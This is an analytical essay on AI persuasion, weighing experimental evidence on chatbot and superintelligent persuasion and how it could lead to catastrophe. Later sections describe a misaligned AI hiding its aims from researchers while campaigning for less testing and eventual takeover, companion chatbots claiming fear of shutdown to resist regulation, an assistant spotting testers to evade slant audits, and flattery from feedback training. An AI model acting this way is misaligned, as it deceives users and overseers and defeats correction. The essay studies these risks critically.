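### Close elections and small groups

An effect too small to notice in a survey can still decide a close election. Trump won Wisconsin in 2016 by 0.77 percentage points. In 95% of simulations by Eady and colleagues, the Russian posts increased the vote for Trump among Twitter users by less than 0.7 points. Twitter users were only about 21% of adults, and a voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes. If the posts had no influence beyond Twitter, the largest plausible change in the margin is therefore about 0.3 points (2 × 0.7 × 0.21), less than half of Trump's margin in Wisconsin.

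The campaign experiments allow a similar calculation. If contact wins over one voter in 800, contacting every voter in Wisconsin would have moved the margin by a quarter of a point. If it wins over one in 175, contacting two-thirds of the state's voters would have reversed the result. So even by the sceptics' figures, contact could decide an election, but only if the most favourable estimate is right, the campaign reaches a very large share of voters and the race is very close.

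A persuader can do much better by finding the few people who are open to persuasion. Working America, the canvassing organisation that took part in the nine new experiments, tested its message on voters early in the campaign, looked for groups that responded, and then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report in a summary for campaigners that in one state this brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. That gain is about 45 times the average effect of one vote in 800. The method found responsive groups only in some elections, and it took money and skill. AI could make it cheaper, since a chatbot can hold the test conversations and record how each kind of voter reacts.

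Many important decisions don't depend on the public's average opinion. A persuader who wants a law changed may need to persuade only a few wavering members of parliament, and reaching twenty people is easy. These members would probably know the subject better than a paid survey participant, which seems to help people resist persuasion a little. In the expert comparison, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

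### What a persuaded person costs

Chen and colleagues compared the price of persuasion by chatbot and by video advertisement. The calculation divides the cost of reaching one person by the probability that this person ends up persuaded:

cost per persuaded person = cost per person reached ÷ lasting effect

They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot, first without payment and then with an offer of $1. They also worked out the price of recruiting people through Prolific. For video, they used the $50 per thousand views that campaign professionals reported paying in 2024. The second row of this table is a variation on their calculation:

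| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, with 1% of its effect in the experiment | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Video, with 14% of its effect in the experiment | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |
| Chat, through an unpaid invitation | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chat, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chat, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

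The result of $48 to $74 for a chatbot against $100 for video depends on assumptions that favor the chatbot. Participants in the experiment had to watch the video, and people at home are less attentive, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive outside the experiment. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. They assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect, although the people who came through Meta seemed less willing to engage than the paid participants. With the median answer, video is roughly seven to ten times cheaper than the chatbot. The figures are best read as a deliberately generous estimate of what chatbots could do in early 2025.

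Newer chatbots would compare somewhat better. On the same question about tuition fees, the seven commercial models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had an average immediate effect of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13 for the older Claude model. If that effect faded at the same rate, chats would cost about a third less per persuaded person. In all these figures, a "persuaded person" is someone who comes to support a policy. Chen and colleagues speak of votes, but changing a vote in a general election would presumably cost far more.

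Price matters less than how many people accept the invitation to chat. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid advertisement, 73, fewer than one in a hundred, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 persuaded people. In the formula, that is a reach of 0.4% and a lasting shift of about 0.02 points. Concentrating the advertising on one close state wouldn't help much, because the same small fraction of its residents would accept.

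### An assistant that people consult every day

An assistant whose answers lean slightly in one direction can influence people who asked only about a tax form or a rash, so the limited demand for misinformation offers little protection. In 2023, Simon and colleagues mentioned chatbots that build relationships with people and then mislead them, but set the possibility aside as "entirely speculative". In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues also expect durable changes in public opinion to remain difficult. But they count state control over AI development, which could build a regime's preferred account of events into the models, among the places where AI's political effects will be greatest.

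Suppose that 60% of a population uses one assistant, and that it has a single full-strength persuasive conversation with each of them. The average would move by 7.7 points at once and by 1.1 after ten months. A more cautious operator might prefer a faint slant every day. If each day's use moves people by d points, and a share q of the accumulated effect survives to the next day, the shift levels off at

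long-run shift = d ÷ (1 − q)

An effect that shrinks to 40% of its original size in a month loses about 3% of what remains each day. If a slant moved each user by 0.1 points a day, an invented figure, the total shift would level off at about 3.3 points per user, or 2 points across the population. It would last as long as the slant continued.

This calculation assumes that each exposure to the slant adds to the effect of the last. If repeated exposure adds nothing, the population moves by only 0.06 points. Repetition can also backfire. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. People who viewed scientific authority favourably found the messages easier to understand each time and became more supportive of climate action. Those who viewed it unfavourably found the messages more tiring and became less supportive.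 A slanted assistant might likewise divide its users without moving the average much, although it could also detect which users were becoming irritated and change its approach.

No study has measured repeated exposure on anything like this scale, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it among the questions for future research. An outside team would struggle to measure it, because a simple experiment needs about 1.4 million people in each group to detect a shift of 0.1 points on a scale where answers have a standard deviation of 30. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce that number, but probably not enough for a university to afford the study. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run the experiment easily and without telling anyone.

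## How much further a superintelligence could go

AI models already out-persuade expert humans in text chats with strangers. A superintelligence might widen that lead a little or a great deal, and no experiment on present systems can settle which. If persuasion kept improving with model size at the rate researchers have measured, a superintelligence would shift opinions by only a few more points per conversation. But researchers measured that rate in short chats, and a superintelligence could use methods they didn't test. The arguments that human psychology limits persuasion are fairly strong for words alone, but weaker for a system that can also choose who delivers a message and forge the evidence a listener would use to check it.

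### The case for a large advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that could help an AI system take over the world. The others are intelligence amplification, strategizing, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter on these superpowers, social manipulation would help a system escape human control, gain support and steer people towards particular actions. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The system would therefore have to out-persuade every government, church, newspaper and advertising agency together, along with whatever AI models they use, which is far harder than beating a champion debater in a chat window.

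A system that was good at AI research wouldn't need social skill at the start, since it might build the skills it lacked. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts the more basic claim that intelligence leads to power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as a human does to a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant and a mouse. The elephant has a much larger brain but can't get the mouse to do very much. So the argument needs reasons why more intelligence would help with persuasion in particular.

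One reason is that a fast system could put the equivalent of days of work into a reply while the other person is still typing. Present models gain a little in a similar way when a reward model picks the best of 12 drafts. The best of 12 is 1.6 standard deviations better than the average draft, the best of 1,000 would be about 3.2 better, and the best of a million about 4.9. Going from a dozen drafts to a million would therefore only triple the gain, and only if the system can tell which draft is best.

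Some messages do seem to be more persuasive than others. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues, and tested them on 25,982 adults. The average message shifted opinion by 5.8 points. After allowing for the issue and the size of the model, the messages' effects still had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, compared with about 1 point between models. Someone who could pick the best of 1,000 such messages without error would gain about 11 points over the average message. That is an upper limit, partly because the smallest models wrote some garbled messages that widen the spread, and partly because nobody can pick without error. But it suggests that judging messages well would help more than writing a great many of them.

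Nobody has properly tested whether longer deliberation makes AI models more persuasive to human listeners. The AI models that beat the debaters answered in under a second, so they can't have deliberated for long. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) compares the same models with their thinking mode on and off, but the listeners are other models.

A superintelligence might also have far more information about each listener, such as ten years of private messages, than was in the survey profiles that added so little in the British experiments. But if the same argument worked best on everybody, even a perfect model of each person would add nothing.

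Running many copies would let a superintelligence reach more people, and the copies could pool what they learn, but it wouldn't make any single conversation more persuasive. This is the best supported of the advantages, since hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note.

The copies could also rehearse on simulated listeners. The reward model in the British study was a crude simulated listener. Hackenburg and colleagues regard its gains as a lower bound, because it chose only among replies written under the same prompt. But a system that searches hard enough for words that move the simulation will find words that exploit the simulation's mistakes, and these may have no effect on a real person. A more intensive search therefore needs a more accurate simulation.

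Finally, a superintelligence could choose who delivers a message and when. The listeners in the experiments heard from strangers at a time that suited the researchers, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. A system could first persuade someone the listener trusts, such as a doctor or a union official, who might then persuade the listener. It could also wait until a listener had just lost a job. Hardly anyone has measured the effects of these choices, but they may offer the largest gains because they don't depend on writing better arguments.

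### Why there might be a ceiling

Mercier, in *Not Born Yesterday*, argues that people are much less gullible than stories about demagogues and charlatans suggest. He attributes this to "open vigilance", a set of mental mechanisms that weigh cues about a message and its source. They guard against harmful beliefs while letting people change their minds when the evidence is good. He reasons that these mechanisms evolved because people needed to learn from others without being exploited. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that religious leaders, politicians and advertisers all find mass persuasion very difficult, and that people are, if anything, too hard to influence.

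The chat experiments partly support open vigilance. Listeners responded to what looked like facts and evidence, as the theory predicts, but they hardly noticed which claims were false.

Kubsch (2026) argues in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* that readers judge a claim by the surface features of the message and by how well it fits what they already know. When a person writes fluently and confidently, that is some evidence that they are competent and will have to answer for mistakes. A language model writes that way whether it is right or wrong, so readers can no longer infer much from the style. They can still check a claim against what they know, but only on subjects they know something about. A superintelligence would therefore find it easier to deceive people about an unfamiliar subject, such as monetary policy, than about their own street.

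Kubsch's argument is theoretical, and he says nobody has yet measured people's vigilance as a disposition, let alone when an AI model is confidently wrong. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, also hypothesizes that language models may bypass human vigilance. Mercier's conclusion may go too far even for human deceivers. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that people discriminate between messages but is much less convinced that deception therefore rarely works.

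Another argument for a ceiling is that the best human persuaders may already be close to what is possible. People have been persuading one another for as long as they have had language, and evolution has strongly favored those who were good at winning allies. It has not favored skill at multiplying large numbers, which is why even a basic calculator easily beats us at that.

The usual reply is that humans vary enormously. If a few politicians and cult leaders can do what nobody else can, the skill has a lot of room at the top. The chat experiments give this reply little support. Hackenburg and colleagues put the standard deviation between persuaders within a group at about 0.7 points, and among the elite debaters they found no variation beyond chance. The sample didn't include a famous orator, and most persuaders held no more than about 25 conversations, so a rare talent could have gone unnoticed.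 Famous orators are doubtful evidence too, since few of them repeated their success in a different country or period, and much of what looks like talent may be the right person turning up at the right time. (A system that could play thousands of different people would have less need of that luck.)

AI models have already exceeded the human range of persuasiveness. Their average effect of 13.9 points was about four points above the best individual human estimate, a gap several times the spread between human persuaders. So evolution hadn't brought persuasion to its limit, at least in text. It shaped human persuasion for face-to-face talk in small groups, where listeners were evolving defences at the same time.

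But the present lead seems to come mostly from making more claims, and the number of claims is close to its limit. If that number explains the whole 4.2-point gap between the restricted models (about 12 claims) and the unrestricted ones (about 37), each doubling added about 2.6 points. Another ten points would then take more than 500 claims in a 14-minute chat, or one every 1.6 seconds, which is faster than anyone can read. To persuade people much more in a chat of the same length, a superintelligence would need better claims or another means of persuasion.

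### Feedback, adaptation and interests

Learning to persuade people is slow because it requires waiting for people to respond. A chess program, by contrast, can play millions of games against itself overnight and get the result of every one. Detecting a one-point difference between two ways of arguing takes about 14,400 listeners in each group, a hundredth of the number needed to detect a 0.1-point difference. If each listener is paid £12 an hour for 15 minutes, one comparison costs about £86,000, or perhaps half that or less with an adjustment for people's earlier answers. More money would not shorten the months it takes to find out whether a changed belief lasts.

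The cost matters much less to a company that can experiment on its own users. It would still have to wait months to learn which effects last, but it could test thousands of approaches at once. Social skill might also come from general ability without much direct practice. The 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o may have been a side effect of training for something else.

Societies also learn to discount a new trick once enough people have heard of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which discusses the risk of "super-persuasion", also warns that people may become so stubborn towards AI persuasion that they ignore accurate and useful advice. Such blanket distrust would still limit what a persuader could do.

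So far there is little sign that people are adapting. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Correcting false beliefs afterwards looks more promising. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), GPT-4o increased people's belief in conspiracy theories, and a later corrective conversation reversed the change. But someone has to notice the false belief, and the believer has to agree to another conversation. Adaptation also often takes years, and a superintelligence might change its methods every week. People with their own AI models would probably be best placed to keep up, so the outcome would depend on how far ahead of those models the persuader is.

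The last argument for a ceiling is that people have interests, and words don't change them. A landlord who would lose a third of his income under rent control has a reason to oppose it however good the chatbot's arguments are. Resistance does depend on the subject. In the expert comparison, AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policy proposals. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of written messages, the effects were small for affirmative action and much larger for veterans' healthcare.

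People act on what they think their interests are. A landlord may support a law if he believes it includes generous compensation, and a forged letter from the ministry could convince him that it does. A superintelligence with money could pay him instead, but that would be a trade rather than manipulation of his beliefs. Interests protect people best when a mistake harms them quickly and seriously. They protect people much less in elections, where a misled voter loses almost nothing from his own vote.

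### People drawn into delusions

Some users have moved much further from their old beliefs than anyone in these experiments. In 2022, a Google engineer became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Since then, users, their families and journalists have described delusions that developed over weeks or months of talking with a chatbot. For a few days in April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so flattering that it renewed the public argument about superhuman persuasion.

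These cases are the best reason to doubt that vigilance always holds. A companion that is available all night, never gets bored and agrees with everything is unlike any source that people evolved to judge. The cases also show that a short trial can miss large effects on a few people. If one user in a thousand shifted by 80 points and the rest not at all, the average would rise by only 0.08 points, which no ordinary experiment would detect.

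These cases of delusion are weaker evidence about mass persuasion, partly because it is often unclear whether the chatbot caused the delusion. If 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness in an ordinary year, then about 125,000 of 500 million users would fall ill that year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have long, strange conversations with one. The people concerned may also have been unusually vulnerable.

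Most importantly, nobody chose these beliefs for the users. In the published accounts, the user typically brought an idea, and the chatbot agreed with it and added to it. Encouraging whatever a person already half believes is much easier than leading a million people with different half-beliefs to the same conclusion. But encouraging those half-beliefs might be enough for a persuader who only wanted to cause confusion.

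### Extending the measured line

The most direct way to estimate what a more capable system could do is to see how persuasion has grown with the size of the model. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared models by training compute, the number of calculations that went into training them. Persuasiveness rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase, so

extra effect = 1.59 × log₁₀(increase in compute)

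A system with 10,000 times the compute would gain 1.59 × 4, or about 6.4 points. The answer depends a good deal on which models the line includes:

| Models | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain from 10,000 times more | Range from the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 6.4 | 4.3 to 8.5 |
| Open models, all given the same chat training | 1.83 | 7.3 | 5.7 to 9.0 |
| Models post-trained by their developers | 0.32 | 1.3 | −4.7 to 7.4 |

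The open models give the clearest comparison because they differ only in size and basic training. The models with developers' own post-training are closer to what a superintelligence would be built from, and among them persuasiveness could easily have no relationship to compute. Grok 3, with an estimated 12 times the compute of GPT-4o, was 2.7 points less persuasive than the newer version of GPT-4o. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is as large as the gain the main trend line predicts from a 160-fold increase in compute. Post-training can therefore completely mask the effect of size, and nobody knows how much more persuasive it could make models.

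Part of the slope may also come from small models that could barely do the task. In the study of written messages, the most capable models were hardly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Claude 3 Opus did not clearly beat a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on whether it was legible, on the right topic and on the right side of the argument. After adjusting for this score, they could no longer detect a statistically significant advantage for larger models. The best models already had perfect scores, which suggests that making models larger would do little to make a 200-word message more persuasive. The researchers are cautious about this conclusion because they did not assign the scores at random.

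The same study shows that extrapolating even one tenfold step beyond the data is unreliable. The slope in the 2024 preprint implies a gain of 2.9 points for a model with ten times as many parameters. The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), uses the same 720 messages. According to Bocconi University, its best-fitting curve predicts a gain of less than one point when a model grows from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters. These estimates from the same experiment differ by a factor of about three, and the uncertainty would be much larger over four tenfold steps.

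Taken at face value, the main line from the chat experiments would bring AI's present 13.9 points to about 20, which is still far from control. If an audience starts at an average of 50, full agreement takes a shift of 50 points, and the line reaches that only after about 23 tenfold increases in compute, more than any foreseeable computer could supply. So if a superintelligence could ever control what people believe, it would have to do something other than act as a larger version of today's chatbots in the same ten-minute chat.

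### What short chats leave out

A line like this shows what happens when the model changes and everything else stays the same. In the British experiments, the model talked for about nine minutes, in a single chat window, with a stranger who was paid to take part, about a policy that mattered little to that person's daily life. It couldn't telephone anyone, come back the following week, or alter what the person found on a search engine. A superintelligence could change all of these conditions, and the slope can't be used to predict what would happen if it did.

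In an experiment, a pensioner who reads that her bank is about to fail has only the chatbot's word for it. At home, she would look at the bank's website, search the news and call her daughter. But a capable system might have already forged a news report, made a fake copy of the website and spoken to the daughter. Each check would then confirm the story, so checking carefully would lead her to the wrong conclusion, and it would hardly matter whether the original message's persuasive effect was 14 points or 20.

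Using more channels also creates more chances to fail. If each forged item has an independent 5% chance of exposing the deception, ten items have about a 40% chance of exposing it. An operation against a whole population would need vast numbers of forgeries, and one exposed forgery can warn everybody. A superintelligence might make fewer mistakes, but it couldn't stop people from comparing what they had seen and heard unless it also controlled how they communicate.

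Months of conversation might build trust in the persuader, but they also give the listener more chances to catch an error, grow bored or talk with someone who disagrees.

### Three possible cases

In the first case, a superintelligence is modestly more persuasive than present models. It shifts the average listener by about 20 points in a conversation, compared with 14 for present models, and the effect fades as it does now, to about 3 points after ten months. This requires only that the measured trend continues and that people agree to talk. This case has the most evidence behind it, but it is still uncertain because the trend is flat among commercial models.

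A strong lead over most people would mean that the system could persuade the majority on most questions they can't check for themselves, and keep them persuaded. The effects of repeated conversations would have to accumulate instead of wearing off. The system would also need a trusted place in people's lives, probably as an assistant they use every day, and enough feedback to learn what works on whom. Rival persuaders would have to be absent or far behind. These conditions are all plausible, and a company with a dominant assistant might meet several of them before anyone built a superintelligence. But no one has measured whether the small effects accumulate. This case could come close to Bostrom's standard, but only if the system were more persuasive than all its opponents combined.

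Near-total control would mean the system could make almost anyone believe almost anything, including things that contradict their own experience and interests. For that to be possible, nearly every argument for a ceiling would have to be wrong. The system would also need to control most of the sources people use to check a claim, including other people, and no comparable AI system could be working against it. The delusion cases show that extreme changes of belief can happen to a few people, but there is no evidence that they could happen to nearly everyone, or that someone else could choose their direction. A system with that much control over news, search and private messages would already have a great deal of power, and persuasion would be only one way to use it.

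## How mass persuasion could lead to catastrophe

People in a country can believe something false for years without great harm, as long as they can still discover the mistake and change course. Changed opinions lead to catastrophe only if someone also gains control of institutions such as the courts and the army, people lose the means to correct their mistakes, or the change becomes permanent. A faction could use AI to win power and keep it. A developer could steer the assistant that most people consult. An AI system with its own goals could persuade people to give it more freedom. Rival persuaders could leave a society unable to agree on the facts in an emergency. None of these scenarios requires near-total control over what people believe, but each depends on a doubtful step, and in most of them persuasion can only start the process.

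### What makes a mistake last

Suppose a skilful campaign brings in a government whose farm policy causes food shortages. In a working democracy, voters go hungry, blame the government and remove it. If the government has the same chance of losing at the end of every term,

expected terms in office = 1 ÷ chance of losing each election

A government with a 50% chance of losing each election lasts two terms on average. If it captures the broadcasters and the election commission and so cuts that chance to 10%, it lasts an average of ten terms, or forty years if each term is four years. If the chance falls to zero, it never leaves office. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a persuader who shifts opinion by a few percentage points and then disables elections could do more lasting damage than one who shifts it by thirty points and leaves elections alone.

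The means of correction include the tools people use to find out what is true. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) suggests that there is probably a point of no return. Once very persuasive systems are common, the people who control them can co-opt any attempt to make AI truthful. If people adopt trustworthy assistants first, the assistants can filter out the manipulation. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that the date that matters is the one after which nobody can prevent a loss of control, which may come well before the loss itself.

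### A faction that wins power and keeps it

Persuasion is most useful to a faction while it is seeking power, since a small shift in opinion can decide a close election. Once in office, the winners can use AI for propaganda, censorship and surveillance. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, adds in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders with exclusive access to the best systems could use them to plan political strategy and find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

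The faction then has to deal with everyone whose cooperation it needs. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has historically been an important check on power. Forethought fears that AI could remove this check. If machines loyal to one leader did the work of soldiers and officials, strikes would lose their force, and the leader could eventually replace even the allies who helped him. He might also have AI systems pursue his goals indefinitely, so his death would not end the regime.

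The weakest step in the argument is from winning office to ruling without anyone's cooperation, and persuading the public does little to bring that about. After a landslide, the generals and most of the judges are still in place. Replacing them and their staff with AI would require systems far more capable than any that existed in 2025, as Forethought acknowledges. It would also require a military willing to deploy those systems under one person's command.

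Existing dictatorships have already taken most of these steps, so persuasion there only has to keep the population quiet. Barnes cites an estimate that paid party workers write about 500 million Chinese social media posts, or 0.5% of the total, work that a language model could obviously do. Regimes could also train AI tutors to instil an ideology, and spend years studying which lessons make pupils less likely to protest. They might do all this badly. In the essay's optimistic scenario, a state launches an AI celebrity that praises the party so crudely that people laugh at it.

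Successful propaganda can also harm the regime that uses it. When beliefs depend on who has power rather than on evidence, bad policies survive. Barnes gives the example of Lysenkoism, the Soviet doctrine that rejected genetics and damaged farming for decades.

### A developer that steers the assistant

A company with a popular assistant can start much closer to its audience than a political party can. In outline, the route looks like this:

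1. The assistant earns trust on questions that users can check, such as train times, recipes and local news.
2. Users extend that trust to questions they can't check, and let the assistant summarise the news for them. In the pessimistic scenario that Barnes describes, they come to trust it more than their own friends on such matters.
3. The developer tilts the answers on a few subjects that affect its own interests, for example a bill that would force it to accept outside audits.
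4. The bill fails, and politicians learn not to propose another.
5. Government departments come to rely on the assistant for their own work, until the state can no longer regulate the company or do without it.

Companion chatbots might do the same through more emotional appeals. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a scenario in which companies threatened with regulation have their companion chatbots tell users that they are afraid of being modified or shut down.

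Developers could take the first steps toward such a catastrophe without bad intentions. Any paid rater can report whether an explanation convinced them, but only an expert can check whether it was correct, so it is easier to train a model to persuade than to explain correctly. An assistant trained on customer feedback will therefore tend to tell people what they want to hear, and its developer may not notice.

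In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, this route ends with a chief executive who is effectively a world dictator, an outcome it calls an "all-too-plausible possibility". But the scenario assumes a power-hungry chief executive and a single company with a commanding lead. AI Futures Project expects that if several companies stay close together, it will be harder for any one group to act against government and civil society. Employees might also object, but Forethought describes how the chief executive could replace them with AI systems and order these to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, without any other human knowing.

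The step from influence to power looks doubtful. A company has no police or courts, and a government that feels threatened can fine it, break it up or arrest its managers. Outsiders may also be able to detect the slant. Suppose a neutral assistant favours one side of a question in 50% of its answers, and the slanted one does so in 55%. By the usual rule of thumb, an outsider needs about 1,600 answers from each to tell them apart, which costs very little. This test fails if the assistant recognises its testers and gives them neutral answers, or if it slants its answers only for a few people who matter.

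### If everyone had the same persuader

It might seem that equal access to persuasive AI would prevent any of this. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then flow to the suppliers, who decide which positions their models will and won't argue for. A very simple model of a contest between two sides shows how:

share of influence = own effort ÷ (own effort + rival's effort)

If influence is proportional to effort, a large campaign with 10 units of effort has 91% of the influence against a charity with 1 unit. If AI makes both of them ten times as effective, the campaign still has 91%, so equally good AI does not by itself change the balance. If AI is so cheap that each side can add the same 20 units, the campaign's share falls to 59%. People who hope AI will help small charities and grassroots activists have this outcome in mind. Suppose instead that two sides have 10 units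 each, and a supplier's model doubles the effort of one but does not produce arguments for the other. The favoured side then gets 67% of the influence, even though both have accounts with the same company.

The side that the supplier turned away could use another company's model, or a free one, so the supplier's power depends on how many other suppliers there are. Forethought expects fewer leading developers in future because training costs are rising, AI that speeds up AI research would help the leader pull ahead, and governments may merge projects for security reasons. It also expects developers to withhold their most dangerous capabilities, including superhuman persuasion, from the public and perhaps from most employees, while chief executives and heads of state demand access.

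Two safety recommendations are in tension. Barnes wants developers to prohibit the use of their products for persuasion and manipulation, while Forethought wants them to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has sole access. A ban that exempted a company's own leaders would give those leaders the sole access that Forethought warns about.

Wide access might also leave citizens better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this depends on what AI replaces, since much ordinary political advocacy is already selective or misleading.

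### A system that campaigns for itself

A misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could cause a catastrophe without persuading anyone to obey it, by building support for more data centres, less testing of AI, and AI control of more factories and weapons. Many people already want some of these things, for profit, for medical progress or out of fear of a rival country, and the system could give them arguments and help them organise. It could also try to persuade the people who supervise it.

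A reader's comment on the online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes how this might end. An AI system convinces everyone that researchers have solved the problem of controlling AI, speeds up the building of robots that can run a civilisation without people, and then takes over. Until the robots are ready, the system needs human labour and has to stay popular.

That wait is the weakest part of the story. It could last years, during which the system would have to hide its aims from researchers, journalists and rival AI systems, any of which might expose a lie. One serious accident could turn the public against the system, though it would probably keep some defenders. In the same pessimistic scenario from Barnes, people are generally confused about whether AI systems have feelings and rights, and they base their views on science fiction and emotionally compelling demonstrations.

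### Whether a small advantage is enough

Nobody knows whether AI will ever be persuasive enough to move a whole country by itself. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that it wouldn't need to be, because it could work through human allies. Lenin and Hitler took over countries with only human powers of persuasion. An AI system could find people with similar ambitions, help many of them at once, drop those who fail and put more effort into those who make progress. A twentieth-century dictator could order his subjects to build weapons and infrastructure, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb, and an AI system with that much power could have people build whatever it would need to operate without them. If no opportunity came, it could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did. AI might even cause the crisis, through mass unemployment.

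The essay responds to a friend of its author who thinks that power resembles an efficient market. In the friend's view, ambitious people have already tried the easy routes to power and others have learned to block them, just as buyers in an efficient market have already taken the easy bargains. The friend adds that an attacker can take over a computer in a moment, but people in a society notice strange events, warn each other and push back.

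The essay replies that revolutions are common and that many dictators kept power for life. It adds that successful dictators were unusually deliberate about seeking power, and that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years in advance, so their success can't have been all luck. This is true, but it doesn't show that scheming for power usually works. Suppose one person in a hundred schemes for power, and scheming raises the chance of becoming a dictator from one in ten million to one in ten thousand. About nine in ten dictators would then be schemers, even though nearly all schemers would fail.

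A system that backed many people at once would have a better chance of seeing one of them take power. With 100 allies who each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. But if each also has a 2% chance of revealing that the system is behind them, the chance of exposure is 87%. Both figures treat the allies as independent, which people competing for power in the same country wouldn't be. The system's success may therefore depend on whether an ally takes power before any of them exposes it.

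The essay is more convincing about the heads of AI companies, whom it calls the most obvious first targets. They expect AI to turn out well, and they are probably inclined to think highly of something they helped to make. Their models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk with close to a billion people. Targeting a handful of executives also avoids the main obstacle to mass persuasion, which is getting people to listen. But the chat experiments show only that AI can move strangers several points on average on a policy scale. They provide almost no evidence about whether it could get a particular executive to take a specific step against the wishes of a board, colleagues and a government.

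Another reader of the essay suggests that coordination may matter more than persuasion. Five capable people with different skills who all trust the same AI system, and therefore each other, could achieve a lot without anyone hearing a brilliant argument.

### When nobody agrees on the facts

A society could also lose its ability to deal with emergencies without anyone intending it. Kokotajlo expects persuasion tools and the defences against them to improve gradually together, so collective reasoning gets somewhat worse but doesn't collapse. He still takes this decline seriously, because a society that is worse at noticing and solving problems will be worse at handling all of them, including war and AI itself.

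Barnes explains how the decline could reinforce itself. Religious and political movements have always lost some of their message as it passed from one believer to the next, and some children reject what their parents teach them. AI could make the message more consistent and the followers more loyal, which would favour the movements that recruit most aggressively. Other people would then fear manipulation by a rival movement's AI, and would limit themselves and their children to news sources and AI tutors from their own side. Each family would have good reason to do this, but together they would split into isolated groups that can hardly cooperate.

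The effect of such isolation in an epidemic could be large. If each patient infects R others when nobody is immune, and a vaccine blocks infection completely, then

share of people who must be immune = 1 − 1 ÷ R

If each infected person would infect four others in a population with no immunity, 75% of people must be immune to stop an epidemic. A fully effective vaccine can still stop it if 20% of people refuse, but not if 30% do. A persuader who turned another 10% of the population against the vaccine would therefore change the outcome, even though most people would still trust their doctors.

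A 2022 article from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that open societies most need shared facts during elections and transfers of power. After a close vote, for example, the losing side has to believe the count. CSET also warns that general cynicism about truth helps politicians who promise to restore order and certainty by restricting free speech. Even unplanned confusion could therefore bring a faction to power.

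The step from disagreement to catastrophe is the hardest to establish. It requires a separate, serious emergency at the wrong moment, and deeply divided societies have survived many of those. Barnes, though worried about persuasion, thinks that most past alarms about declining public reasoning were wrong, and that social media probably doesn't increase polarisation. An attempt to exploit a real crisis also failed. Early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, someone used a hacked Ukrainian news site to post a deepfake of President Zelensky surrendering, but others quickly exposed it. Ukrainians still had sources they trusted, however. A society in which each group believes only its own AI assistant would find it much harder to agree in time on whether such a video was real.

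### Would a superintelligence need to persuade anyone?

A superintelligence would have ways to gain power besides mass persuasion. Forethought lists persuasion alongside weapons development, strategic planning and hacking as abilities that could help someone seize power. In its most direct scenarios, a small group gives orders to automated forces, hacks them or secretly builds its own. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when others did not intervene. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also predicts much quicker paths to power than the one it describes.

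Persuasion would therefore matter most as a separate danger in a period when AI persuades very well but can't yet plan and act on its own over months. Barnes estimated the chance that each of three persuaders would become feasible at least a year before AI could make such long-term plans:

| Persuader | What it achieves with about half the people who use it | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | After talking with it, they trust it above other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
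| Companion | After some months, they have an emotional bond with it, and it sways their opinions like a charismatic, opinionated partner | 30% |
| Assistant | They prefer its advice to their friends' on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news | 30% |

Barnes calls these figures "very made-up", and they date from before ChatGPT. The experiments since then don't show whether the figures are accurate, because those experiments measured opinions about policies rather than whom people trust.

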